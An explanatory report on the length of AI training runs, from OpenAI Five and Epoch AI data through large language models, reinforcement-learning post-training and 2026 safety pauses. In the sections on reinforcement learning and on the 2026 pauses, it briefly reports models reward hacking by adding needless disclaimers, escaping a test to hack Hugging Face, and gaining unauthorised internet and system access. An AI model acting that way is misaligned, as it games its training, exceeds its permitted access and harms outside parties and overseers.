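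The team could not speed this up by storing games and reusing them. Learning slowed significantly when the data was only a few minutes old, because the system had already changed, and using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Faster training therefore required more machines to play games as well as more GPUs to learn from them. Even then, in tests on early training, a batch eight times as large made learning only about 2.5 times as fast, although Berner and colleagues thought the benefit might increase later in the run.

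The published compute for OpenAI Five, about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP when it beat the world champions, covers only the GPUs that updated the parameters. Those GPUs accounted for roughly 30% of the cost, and most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the system's moves.

### Was OpenAI Five a single run?

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, the 296 days that Epoch AI lists. During that time, the team changed the training code, the network and the information the system received about the game, Dota 2. The game's publisher also released new versions with different rules and items. Restarting after each change would have taken too long, so the engineers developed a method they called surgery, which transfers what a network has learned to a modified one. They used it more than 20 times, or about once every two weeks.

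To enlarge a layer, for example, the engineers gave the new units random incoming connections but set their outgoing connections to zero, so the enlarged system at first played exactly as the old one had. As training continued, the outgoing connections moved away from zero and the new units began to contribute. In August 2018, the team used surgery to expand the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. When the game itself changed, the engineers could not keep the system's behaviour identical, so they tried to keep its skill the same. Some attempts failed, and the team had to go back to an earlier version.

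Berner and colleagues call the ten months a single training run, but they report only 180 days of actual training. The rest was lost to restarts and reversals. They acknowledge that surgery makes the line between runs "much fuzzier". If the team had started from scratch after five months, the final run would not have included those months, even though the project would have used the same chips for the same time.

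Calling it one run is reasonable because the final system kept what it had learned from the start. But ten months is a poor guide to how long such a system needs to train. After OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, the team trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and version of the game. It took about two months and less than a fifth of the compute, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. (The paper gives two end dates for Rerun, 12 June and 12 July 2019, but only the later one fits a two-month run that began on 18 May.)

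Rerun's two months are a better comparison for language models than OpenAI Five's ten. The ten months include much of the system's development time, while language model developers usually settle the design before the main run. Surgery still saved the team a great deal of time. Berner and colleagues calculate that 20 separate two-month runs would have taken 40 months, though the team would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a new run.

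### How much training times varied

In almost every year of the decade, some notable models trained for a day or less while others took weeks or months. The table gives the shortest and longest training times in Epoch AI's data by year of publication.

| Year | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dropout on CIFAR (vision), 1.4 hours | AlexNet (vision), 5.5 days |
| 2014 | TA-CNN (vision), 3 hours | SPPNet (vision), 28 days |
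| 2016 | Named-entity model (language), 8 hours | Xception (vision), 30 days |
| 2018 | QRNN (language), 12 hours | GPT-1 (language), 30 days |
| 2019 | CamemBERT (language), 1 day | OpenAI Five (games), 296 days |

Some of this variation is due to the amount of data. Xception, for example, trained for three days on ImageNet and for more than a month on JFT, a larger dataset. But a long run did not necessarily use much compute. In 2019, trRosetta, which predicts the shapes of proteins, trained for 45 days. Facebook's language model RoBERTa Large, trained the same year, took five days and used more than 200 times as much compute.

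Epoch AI lists training times for 76 notable models published from 2010 to 2019. The median is just under four days, but a few very long runs pull the mean up to 14 days. OpenAI Five alone adds almost four days to the mean. Nearly two-thirds of the models trained for a week or less, and only five took more than 30 days. The median is a poor estimate for the largest models. T5-11B took five times as long as the median, and AlphaStar took 11 times as long.

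## How long have the largest language-model runs taken since 2020?

The largest language-model runs took about a month in 2020 and about three months in 2022, and those with known lengths stayed close to three months until early 2025. Later figures are scarce. The best-documented runs from late 2025 took 30 to 47 days, but they used at most about a hundredth of the compute of that year's largest known run.

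### Lengths of 17 large runs

Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which does not separate the lengths that developers stated from those that analysts worked out. The last column shows this distinction. "Stated" means the developer gave the length, and "calculated" means it follows from chip-hours or speeds that the developer published. "Estimated" means the length depends on leaks, press reports or assumptions, and "unclear" means the figure's origin is uncertain.

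| Model | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Days | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | Jan 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1,024 | 30 | Stated |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 4,096 | 38 | Stated |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6,144 | 64 | Stated |
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | Feb 2023 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2,048 | 21 | Stated |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 25,000 | 95 | Estimated |
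| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | Jul 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 1,000 | 72 | Calculated |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | Sep 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | up to 4,096 | 180 | Unclear |
| Titan (Amazon) | Sep 2023 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 13,760 | 48 | Stated |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | – | 100 | Estimated |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | – | 104 | Estimated |
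| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | up to 6,144 | 92 | Calculated |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | up to 16,384 | 89 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 | 54 | Stated |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | about 100,000 | 90 | Estimated |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | Jul 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | – | 133 | Unclear |
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | Sep 2025 | 3.2 × 10^24 | tens of thousands | 30 | Stated |
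| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Dec 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 512, then 1,024 | 47 | Stated |

The compute figures for DeepSeek-V3, LongCat-Flash and Olmo 3 come from published parameter and token counts. The lengths of the two runs in the table that used the most compute, Grok 3 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, are estimates, so the evidence on length is weakest for these runs.

### From one month to three

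The lengthening is clearest in the language models in Epoch AI's table that used more training compute than any earlier language model there. Meena, a chatbot that Google described in January 2020, trained for 30 days. GPT-3 came next, with its doubtful estimate of 15 days, followed by Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG at 32 days. PaLM took 64 days and GPT-4 about 95. Run lengths then stopped increasing, with an estimated 100 days for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 90 for Grok 3.

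The change happened earlier than publication dates suggest. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, a year before publishing it, and OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. If the estimate of 95 days is right, GPT-4's run began in about May 2022, soon after Google published PaLM. The longest runs at the leading developers therefore lengthened from between five and six weeks to about three months in less than two years.

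These developers trained for longer even though they also used far more chips than their predecessors. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a review of how developers split training among chips, reports that Gopher was trained on four groups of 1,024 TPU chips and PaLM on two groups of 3,072. Splitting the work did not yet add much time either. Gopher's parameters and optimiser data took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory, at least 160 times what one TPU core could hold, so DeepMind had to divide the model itself as well as the data. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, puts the overhead of doing both at only 10%.

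Meta's LLaMA-65B is the main exception to the trend. Meta's figure for its training time is 21 days, compared with 38 for Gopher, although the two models needed similar amounts of compute and Meta used half as many chips. The difference is partly because Meta's Nvidia A100s were faster than DeepMind's TPUs. But Meta also calculated the 21 days by dividing its 1.4 trillion training tokens by the speed of its cluster, about 380 tokens per second for each of 2,048 chips. This leaves out any stoppages, so the run probably took longer.

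The number of chips strongly affects how long a run takes. Meta trained its next model, Llama 2-70B, with about one and a half times as much compute as LLaMA-65B, but on about half as many chips of the same type. At the same speed per chip, the run would have taken 63 days, compared with the recorded 72.

### Six runs of about three months

Six models in Epoch AI's table used more than 10^25 FLOP: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their training runs lasted between 89 days, for Llama 3.1 405B, and 104 days. Run lengths varied much more among the table's six language models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, from 21 days for a ByteDance model to 180 days for Falcon-180B.

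Grok 3's training run used about seventeen times as much compute as GPT-4's, but its recorded length was five days shorter. The estimates imply that xAI used four times as many chips as OpenAI and got over four times as much work per second from each. Most of the gain per chip came from using H100s instead of A100s, since H100s have about three times the peak speed.

The six figures are close partly because of how people estimate them. GPT-4's 95 days is the midpoint of the 90 to 100 days that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in July 2023 from unnamed sources. SemiAnalysis also reported that the run used about 25,000 A100s at a utilisation of 32% to 36%. These numbers are consistent with Epoch AI's compute figure, since 25,000 A100s would need an average utilisation of 33% to perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days, but OpenAI has not confirmed any of them. With the same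 chips and compute, a utilisation of 40% would shorten the run to 78 days.

Gemini's 100 days is a round number. Google said that it trained the model on a large fleet of TPUs in several data centres, but did not say how many TPUs it used or how long training took. Mistral Large's 104 days is about 2,500 hours, and a round number of hours is more likely to be an assumption than a measurement. Grok 3's 90 days is about three months. An analyst who knows that big runs usually take about three months may assume the same for the next one, and readers may then mistake that assumption for further evidence of the pattern.

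The two runs with better evidence support a length of roughly three months. NVIDIA reported that it trained Nemotron-4 340B on up to 6,144 H100s at a utilisation of about 41%. At that speed, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 84 days if every chip were in use throughout. NVIDIA started with fewer chips and added more, so 92 days is plausible. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's chip-hours imply a minimum of about 78 days. The largest runs of 2022 to 2024 therefore probably took roughly three months, but the evidence does not establish that their lengths were all within two weeks of each other.

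### How long did Grok 3 take?

Grok 3 used by far the most training compute of the six, and public announcements put limits on when xAI trained it. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune* that xAI had brought Colossus, its supercomputer in Memphis, online over the Labor Day weekend, which ended on 2 September 2024. In early January 2025, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, announced that pretraining was complete and had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2. *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, a Tom's Hardware article, inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus, with its roughly 100,000 H100s. If all the pretraining took place there, it lasted no more than about four months.

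A 90-day run fits inside that period but would have required unusually high utilisation. To reach 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 100,000 H100s would have needed to average 45% utilisation, counting any stoppages. Meta's Llama run, on a sixth as many chips, stayed below 45% even with stoppages excluded. At 40% utilisation, Grok 3 would have taken 102 days, and at 35% it would have taken 117, which still just fits between the two announcements.

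The compute may also be lower than Epoch AI's figure. If Grok 2 used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Musk's factor of ten gives 3 × 10^26 for Grok 3, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 88 days at 40% utilization. Pretraining therefore probably took three to four months, and the 90 days in the table is at the short end of that range.

### Smaller clusters and longer runs

Some of the longest runs of the period were by developers with few chips. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 A100s for 90 days, according to Epoch AI. Amazon trained AlexaTM 20B on 128 A100s for 120 days, and Huawei trained PanGu-Σ on 512 of its own Ascend processors for about 100 days. Each of these runs was about as long as GPT-4's but used less than a fortieth of the compute. BLOOM belongs in the same group. In 2023, hundred-day runs were new only for developers with tens of thousands of chips.

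Two models from September 2023 show how cluster size affects training time. Amazon's Titan used slightly more compute than Falcon-180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and both developers used A100s. Amazon used 13,760 and finished in 48 days. The institute used at most 4,096, and its run is listed at 180 days.

Falcon's 180 days is still surprisingly long, because the institute reported a total of about 7 million GPU-hours, which 4,096 chips could supply in 71 days. Spread over 180 days, that total averages only about 1,600 chips. Either the institute had far fewer than 4,096 chips for most of the period, or the run stood idle for much of it. The 180 days may also be a rounded "six months".

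LG's EXAONE 4.0 is the longest run in the table after Falcon, at 133 days, although the model has only 32 billion parameters. Its compute implies about 14 trillion training tokens. LG would have needed about 780 H100s to process them in that time at the speed per chip that the Allen Institute achieved with Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is the same size, and its main pretraining stage took 44.5 days on an average of about 915 chips. That stage was shorter mostly because Ettinger and colleagues used less text, 5.5 trillion tokens. A developer with a few hundred chips can train a small model on as much text as the largest companies use if it can wait more than four months.

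### Designs that shorten a run

DeepSeek-V3 and LongCat-Flash took less time than their sizes suggest because they are mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each token therefore uses only a fraction of the model's parameters, and training compute depends mostly on that fraction.

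DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours in total, or 54 days, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months.

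If all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters had been active for every token, training would have required about 18 times as much compute, and the same cluster would have needed more than two and a half years. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, was trained on a similar amount of text. It required more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and Meta used eight times as many chips for longer.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model with almost the same amount of computation as DeepSeek-V3 in just over half the time. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The model has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active on average. The number ranges from 18.6 billion to 31.3 billion per token because some of the model's experts do no computation, and tokens can be sent to more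 or fewer of them. Using the average, training on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meituan's run was therefore shorter because its cluster was larger. The company used tens of thousands of accelerators but did not name the type. About 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done the same work in 30 days, so Meituan's chips must have been much slower, or the company must have used them less efficiently or not all at once. The run was available 98.48% of the time, so stoppages took up only about 11 hours of the 30 days.

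The team also saved some time at the start by training a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, then stacking two copies of it to make the full 28-layer model and continuing from there. In tests on a smaller model, this method made the error rise at first but then fall faster than from a random start. The 14-layer stage covered less than 1% of the text, so the length of the run is almost the same whether or not Meituan's 30 days include it.

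DeepSeek-V3 and LongCat-Flash each used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute and about a hundredth of Grok 3's, so they do not show that the largest runs had become shorter. A developer with 100,000 chips can use the same kind of design to train a larger model on more text, and the run can still last three months.

### Models from 2026

The public evidence on the leading models of 2026 consists mostly of scattered dates. The news site *The Information* reported on 24 March that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told staff that the company had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview dates the internal release of the model's first early version to 24 February. Both dates limit when pretraining could have ended, but without start dates they don't show whether the runs took two months or six.

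Musk has been more open about what his company is training, but it is hard to work out from his remarks how long the runs last. xAI released Grok 4, the next model after Grok 3, in July 2025. The company's presentation showed the same amount of pretraining compute for both, and it may have built them on the same pretrained model, in which case Grok 4 would not count as a new pretraining run. On 8 April 2026, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2, xAI's newer supercomputer, had seven models in training, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

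Musk reportedly said that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model would take about two months. That would be shorter than Grok 3's run, even though the model is probably much larger. Whether two months is realistic depends on how many of the parameters are active and how many tokens the model trains on. If a tenth of the parameters are active and the model trains on 30 trillion tokens, the run would need 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 53 days at 40% utilisation. With all the parameters active, the same cluster would need almost a year and a half. Two months is therefore possible for a mixture-of-experts model, and newer chips would make it easier. But it is a round figure from an executive, and weaker evidence than the lengths that DeepSeek and Meituan published for completed runs.

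### The decline in disclosure

In 2021 and 2022, the companies with the most compute still published enough detail to reconstruct their training runs. For PaLM, Google reported the number of chips and how it divided the model among them. A year later, it released PaLM 2 without any details of the computing infrastructure, an omission that *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* calls regrettable. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

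Epoch AI's table reflects the change, with 16 models from 2023 that work with language but only five from 2024 and two from 2025. Google DeepMind's entries after Gemini 1.0 Ultra are systems for predicting protein structures, controlling robots and forecasting the weather. Meta's only entry after Llama 3.1 405B is a video generator. PaLM is the last of Google's flagship language models in the table whose training time the company itself published. The table includes no Anthropic models.

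Some of the drop may be due to the time it takes to find and record published figures. Olmo 3 and LongCat-Flash were both released with training durations in late 2025, and neither is in the table. But their developers also let anyone download the models' parameters. Companies that sell access to their models have more reason to keep details of their training runs private, because a competitor who knew the number of chips and the length of a run could make a good estimate of its compute and cost.

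As a result, most of the known runs since early 2025 are for mid-sized models from developers that publish their methods. The lengths of those runs are weak evidence of how long runs take at the companies with the largest clusters.

### Grok 3 and the original Transformer

The larger version of the 2017 Transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight chips and used 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Less than eight years later, Grok 3 trained for about 90 days on 100,000 chips and used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, by the estimates above. Its run lasted about 26 times as long, on 12,500 times as many chips, and used 47 million times as much compute.

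Grok 3's training would have taken about 450,000 years at the speed of the Transformer's eight chips. At its average speed during Grok 3's run, Colossus took about a sixth of a second to perform as many operations as the Transformer's entire training required.

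## How much time does training after pretraining add?

In the best-documented cases, post-training took between nine days and about a month. The largest developers have published almost nothing about how long their post-training takes, although OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that they had interrupted it for safety reasons.

### Why most recorded lengths leave it out

Epoch AI defines training time to include every phase, but its staff can only record what developers publish, which is usually the length of pretraining. The figures in the previous section for DeepSeek-V3, LongCat-Flash and Olmo 3 cover pretraining alone.

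Until recently, training after pretraining added little time. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, quotes DeepSeek's reported total of 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training of V3. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, which leaves about 124,000 for everything afterwards, or two and a half days on the company's 2,048 chips.

Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, especially for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart showing about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If xAI used the same chips equally efficiently in both stages, the stages took about the same time, and counting only pretraining would miss about half the training time.

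A model's release date does not show how long training after pretraining took, because the model also goes through internal tests and outside safety checks after its last stage of training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described these steps in a 2024 interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

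In each cycle, the model writes answers to a batch of questions, a procedure scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Writing the answers is usually the slowest part of reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that this step dominated both elapsed time and energy use. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a document at once. A model writing an answer must produce its tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. More chips let it write more answers at the same time, but each answer still takes nearly as long.

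*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax that can generate up to 80,000 tokens per answer. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, such an answer takes about 27 minutes. If every cycle had to wait for one, 1,000 cycles would take 18.5 days, no matter how many answers the cluster could generate at once. By comparison, a pretraining step for Llama 3.1 405B took about six seconds.

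Answers also tend to get longer as reinforcement learning proceeds, so later cycles are slower than early ones. MiniMax's engineers reduced the computation needed for long answers by changing how their M1 model compares each token with earlier ones. By their calculation, M1 uses about a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a rival model, to write 100,000 tokens, but it still has to write them in order.

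How long scoring takes depends on the task. A program can check a mathematical answer against a known solution almost instantly. For software problems, MiniMax's team ran the model's code in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, and based the reward on whether it worked. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, another model judged the answers. If a set of software tests takes ten minutes, adding training GPUs will not make the tests run faster.

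Some of the answers teach the model nothing. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the time spent generating the answers is wasted. Olmo 3's developers therefore removed questions that the model already answered correctly too often.

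Developers can save time by using each batch of answers for several updates, as MiniMax's team did with 16 updates per batch. After the first update, however, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. The training program corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the answer. Standard methods ignore some tokens for which this ratio has moved too far from 1. MiniMax's team found that these included rare but useful words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning.

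CISPO, a reinforcement learning method, limits the importance-sampling weights but lets every token contribute to the update. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, it matched the performance of DAPO, another method, in half as many steps. If each step takes the same time, that halves the length of the run without adding chips.

Developers can also save time by starting the next batch before the slowest answers are finished. But those answers then come from an older version of the model, which can make learning worse, as it did for OpenAI Five when its data was only a few minutes old.

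### Documented runs

The table lists the reinforcement-learning runs with the best published evidence. For DeepSeek-R1, the time also includes fine-tuning.

| Model | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 H800s | 198 hours (8.3 days) | 101,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800s | 80 hours (3.3 days) | 41,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s | 3 weeks | 258,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | – | about 5 days | – |
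| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (continuation) | 224 H100s | 21 days | 113,000 |

DeepSeek published the training times for R1-Zero and R1 in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The 80 hours for R1 understate the work behind it, because the team first needed R1-Zero to write solutions to thousands of problems. The team kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some of these in a more natural style, a language model followed their examples to rewrite others, and people checked the results. The team used this material to prepare R1 for its first stage of reinforcement learning. The partly trained R1 then produced most of the roughly 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning.

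Together, R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours, or 11.6 days. The calendar time must have been longer, since people had to write and check examples between the stages.

DeepSeek built both models on V3's pretrained base. The extra training used about 147,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 for producing fine-tuning data, or 5.5% of what V3's pretraining used. It took 11.6 days, or 21% of the 54 days that pretraining took. The share of time is larger than the share of GPU-hours because DeepSeek used only a quarter as many chips for post-training.

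MiniMax's three weeks are consistent with its reported rental cost of $534,700, which at $2 per GPU-hour would pay for 512 chips for about 22 days. But the three weeks cover only reinforcement learning. The company had first trained an existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on examples of long reasoning. With 45.9 billion parameters active for each token, the extra pretraining needed about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have taken the same 512 chips about four months at 40% utilisation.

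The three weeks probably also exclude time the team spent solving problems before the full run. In one case, the programs that generated the model's answers and the programs that trained it used slightly different numerical precision, and the model's rewards did not rise until engineers fixed the mismatch.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that the final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, with at least one day lost to instability. An earlier stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A full set of test runs for that stage at different learning rates (the size of each change to the parameters) needed only about 18 hours, but problems with the cluster spread the work over several days.

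After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which increased total training time from 56 days to 77. The extra 113,000 chip-hours were only about 12% of what the main pretraining stage used.

Preparing data for post-training can take far more chip time than the training itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate and filter training data. The 77 days do not include this work, which took five times as many GPU-hours as Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, although Frontier's chips are slower.

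Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most detailed public account of reinforcement learning at a leading company in 2026, but it does not give the length of a run. It describes a problem in February with the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which had begun to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by adding unnecessary disclaimers to gain a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. If the run continued at the same speed, this added about three days.

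### Several releases from one base

Olmo 3 Instruct, which follows instructions, and Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length, both start from the same pretrained base. Pretraining that base took 47 days, so adding the two models' full training times would count those days twice.

Even for a single model, the length of training depends on where the count starts. Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days counting only the continued reinforcement learning, 26 with the earlier reinforcement learning, and 77 from the first step of pretraining. The end can be just as hard to define. MiniMax released two versions of M1, one limited to answers of 40,000 tokens and one to 80,000, and the first is a copy saved partway through the run that produced the second.

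When a model is built on a published base, Epoch AI counts only the later training. DeepSeek released V3 before R1, so R1's training time would be at most 12 days. If DeepSeek had not published V3, the same training would have counted as about 66 days. A trend based on such records could therefore show training getting shorter simply because developers release base models earlier.

The time from the start of pretraining to a release can also be much longer than any single run. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's base, as its presentation suggests, about nine or ten months passed between the start of pretraining and Grok 4's release. During that time, the company released Grok 3 and could have tested models or stopped training.

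A model's release date also doesn't show when its training ended. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, a day after disclosing that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, plausibly guesses that the model had finished training some time earlier and spent the last few weeks before release in checks.

Pretraining time is the most consistent measure for comparing a training run with those from the 2010s or with most entries in Epoch AI's dataset. The total time to make a finished model also includes each later training stage and the gaps between stages.

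### The pauses of 2026

If a developer pauses a 60-day run for 11 days, the run takes 71 days, and its effective training time falls to 85% of that total. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several such pauses in 2026 but did not give the start and end dates of the affected runs.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused the training to strengthen its safeguards after its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and after early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI later said that the pause had not stopped all research.

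The company also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The hold ended on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September. The word "planned" suggests that the run had not begun. If so, the hold delayed the run but did not lengthen it.

OpenAI paused training again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the restart to 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement, which gives the same date for resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. A run interrupted by both pauses would have lost about 25 days.

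Anthropic's pause is harder to convert into days. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic suspended higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with the tools and scoring the model uses to learn from them. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, which is broader than Anthropic's own account. A run could have continued with its other environments, so the pause may have added several weeks to some runs and nothing to others.

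In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and withdrew them until they were fixed. The freeze applied only to changes, so training on the remaining environments could have continued.

New safeguards can slow a run even after it resumes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system needs extra computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to write answers and take actions. If the company added no chips to cover this, generating answers that once took ten days would take about twelve.

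### A delayed start is not a longer run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In an essay quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic could extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives the same dates and reports that the company would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and install more secure computing systems.

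This delay does not add to the run's wall-clock time, because the run has not begun. If a three-month run starts in early January instead of late November, it finishes in early April instead of late February, but it still takes three months. It could take less time if Anthropic has more chips by then.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The wait comes after training, so it doesn't lengthen the run.

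## How fast have training runs been getting longer?

Epoch AI's estimates of how fast training runs have lengthened range from 1.2x to 1.53x a year, depending on the models and period covered. Among the largest language models, most of the known growth came before 2023. Too few later runs have known lengths to tell whether the growth has stopped.

### Estimates for notable and frontier models

The estimates in the table all come from Epoch AI's own dataset, so they share many of the same runs and the same errors.

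| Models | Period | Growth a year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, excluding fine-tuned models | since 2010 | 1.2x | not given | 3.8 years |
| Notable | about a decade | about 1.3x | not given | 2.6 years |
| Top five language models by compute | since 2020 | 1.4x | 1.3x–1.5x (90%) | 2.1 years |
| Top ten models by compute | since 2018 | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x (80%) | 1.6 years |

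The 1.2x figure is from Emberson, whose table of 185 models is public. Epoch AI's staff gave the figure of about 1.3x informally and did not describe a method. For the top five, Epoch AI used 38 language models, each among the five largest by compute when its developer published it. Epoch AI produced the highest estimate in a separate analysis of why training compute has grown, where it fitted trends to the number of chips, their speed and the training time.

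The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Small differences in the growth factor compound quickly. If training runs start at 30 days, they reach about 75 days after five years of growth at 1.2x a year, but about 250 days at 1.53x.

The two frontier estimates are closer than they look. The range for the top ten spans the 10th to 90th percentiles, so it covers only 80% of the results. A 90% interval for the top ten would be roughly 1.33x to 1.76x, which overlaps most of the interval for the top five.

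### From a list of runs to a growth rate

As an equation, the log-linear fit is:

log(days) = a + b × date

The slope b minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each run's difference from the average date by its difference from the average log length, adds up the products, and divides the total by the sum of the squared date differences. With natural logarithms, the yearly growth factor is e to the power b.

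Since 2020, seven language models in Epoch AI's table have used more compute than any earlier language model there: Meena (30 days), GPT-3 (15), Megatron-Turing NLG (32), PaLM (64), GPT-4 (95), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (100) and Grok 3 (90). A straight line fitted to the natural log of their training times against date has a slope of 0.35 per year, which means training times grew by a factor of 1.41 per year. This matches Epoch AI's headline figure for the top five.

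Seven runs are too few for a reliable estimate of the growth factor. A bootstrap draw that leaves out GPT-3 and includes Grok 3 twice gives a factor of 1.28, while one that leaves out Grok 3 and includes GPT-3 twice gives 1.63. For its top-ten estimate, Epoch AI made 500 draws and reported the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the results.

Epoch AI also repeated the top-ten analysis with the top five and the top 15, and with start years from 2017 to 2019, and the results changed little. But every version started before 2020 and fitted a single line to the whole period, so none of them could show whether growth slowed after 2023.

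### Why the estimates differ

Run lengths did not grow steadily after 2010. The table groups the 185 models behind Emberson's estimate by publication date.

| Published | Models | Median training time |
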